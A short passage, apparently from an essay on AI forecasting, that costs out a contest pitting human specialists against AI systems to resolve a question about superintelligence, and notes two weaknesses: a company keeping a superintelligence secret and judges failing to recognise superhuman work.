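The human side of the contest would take 1,200 months of work, or 100 person-years, which would cost $50 million at $500,000 a year for each specialist. The body would need to pay for it only once, as long as the tasks stayed secret, and could then test new systems every year. Forecasters could also predict how many fields AI would win in 2028 and 2029, so they could be scored before the main question resolved.

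The question has two weaknesses that better wording can't remove. A company could build a superintelligence and keep it secret, and the answer would then be "no" even though the event had happened. In fields such as fiction or strategy, human judges might also fail to recognise work better than anything they could do themselves, so a "no" would be weaker evidence there than in mathematics.
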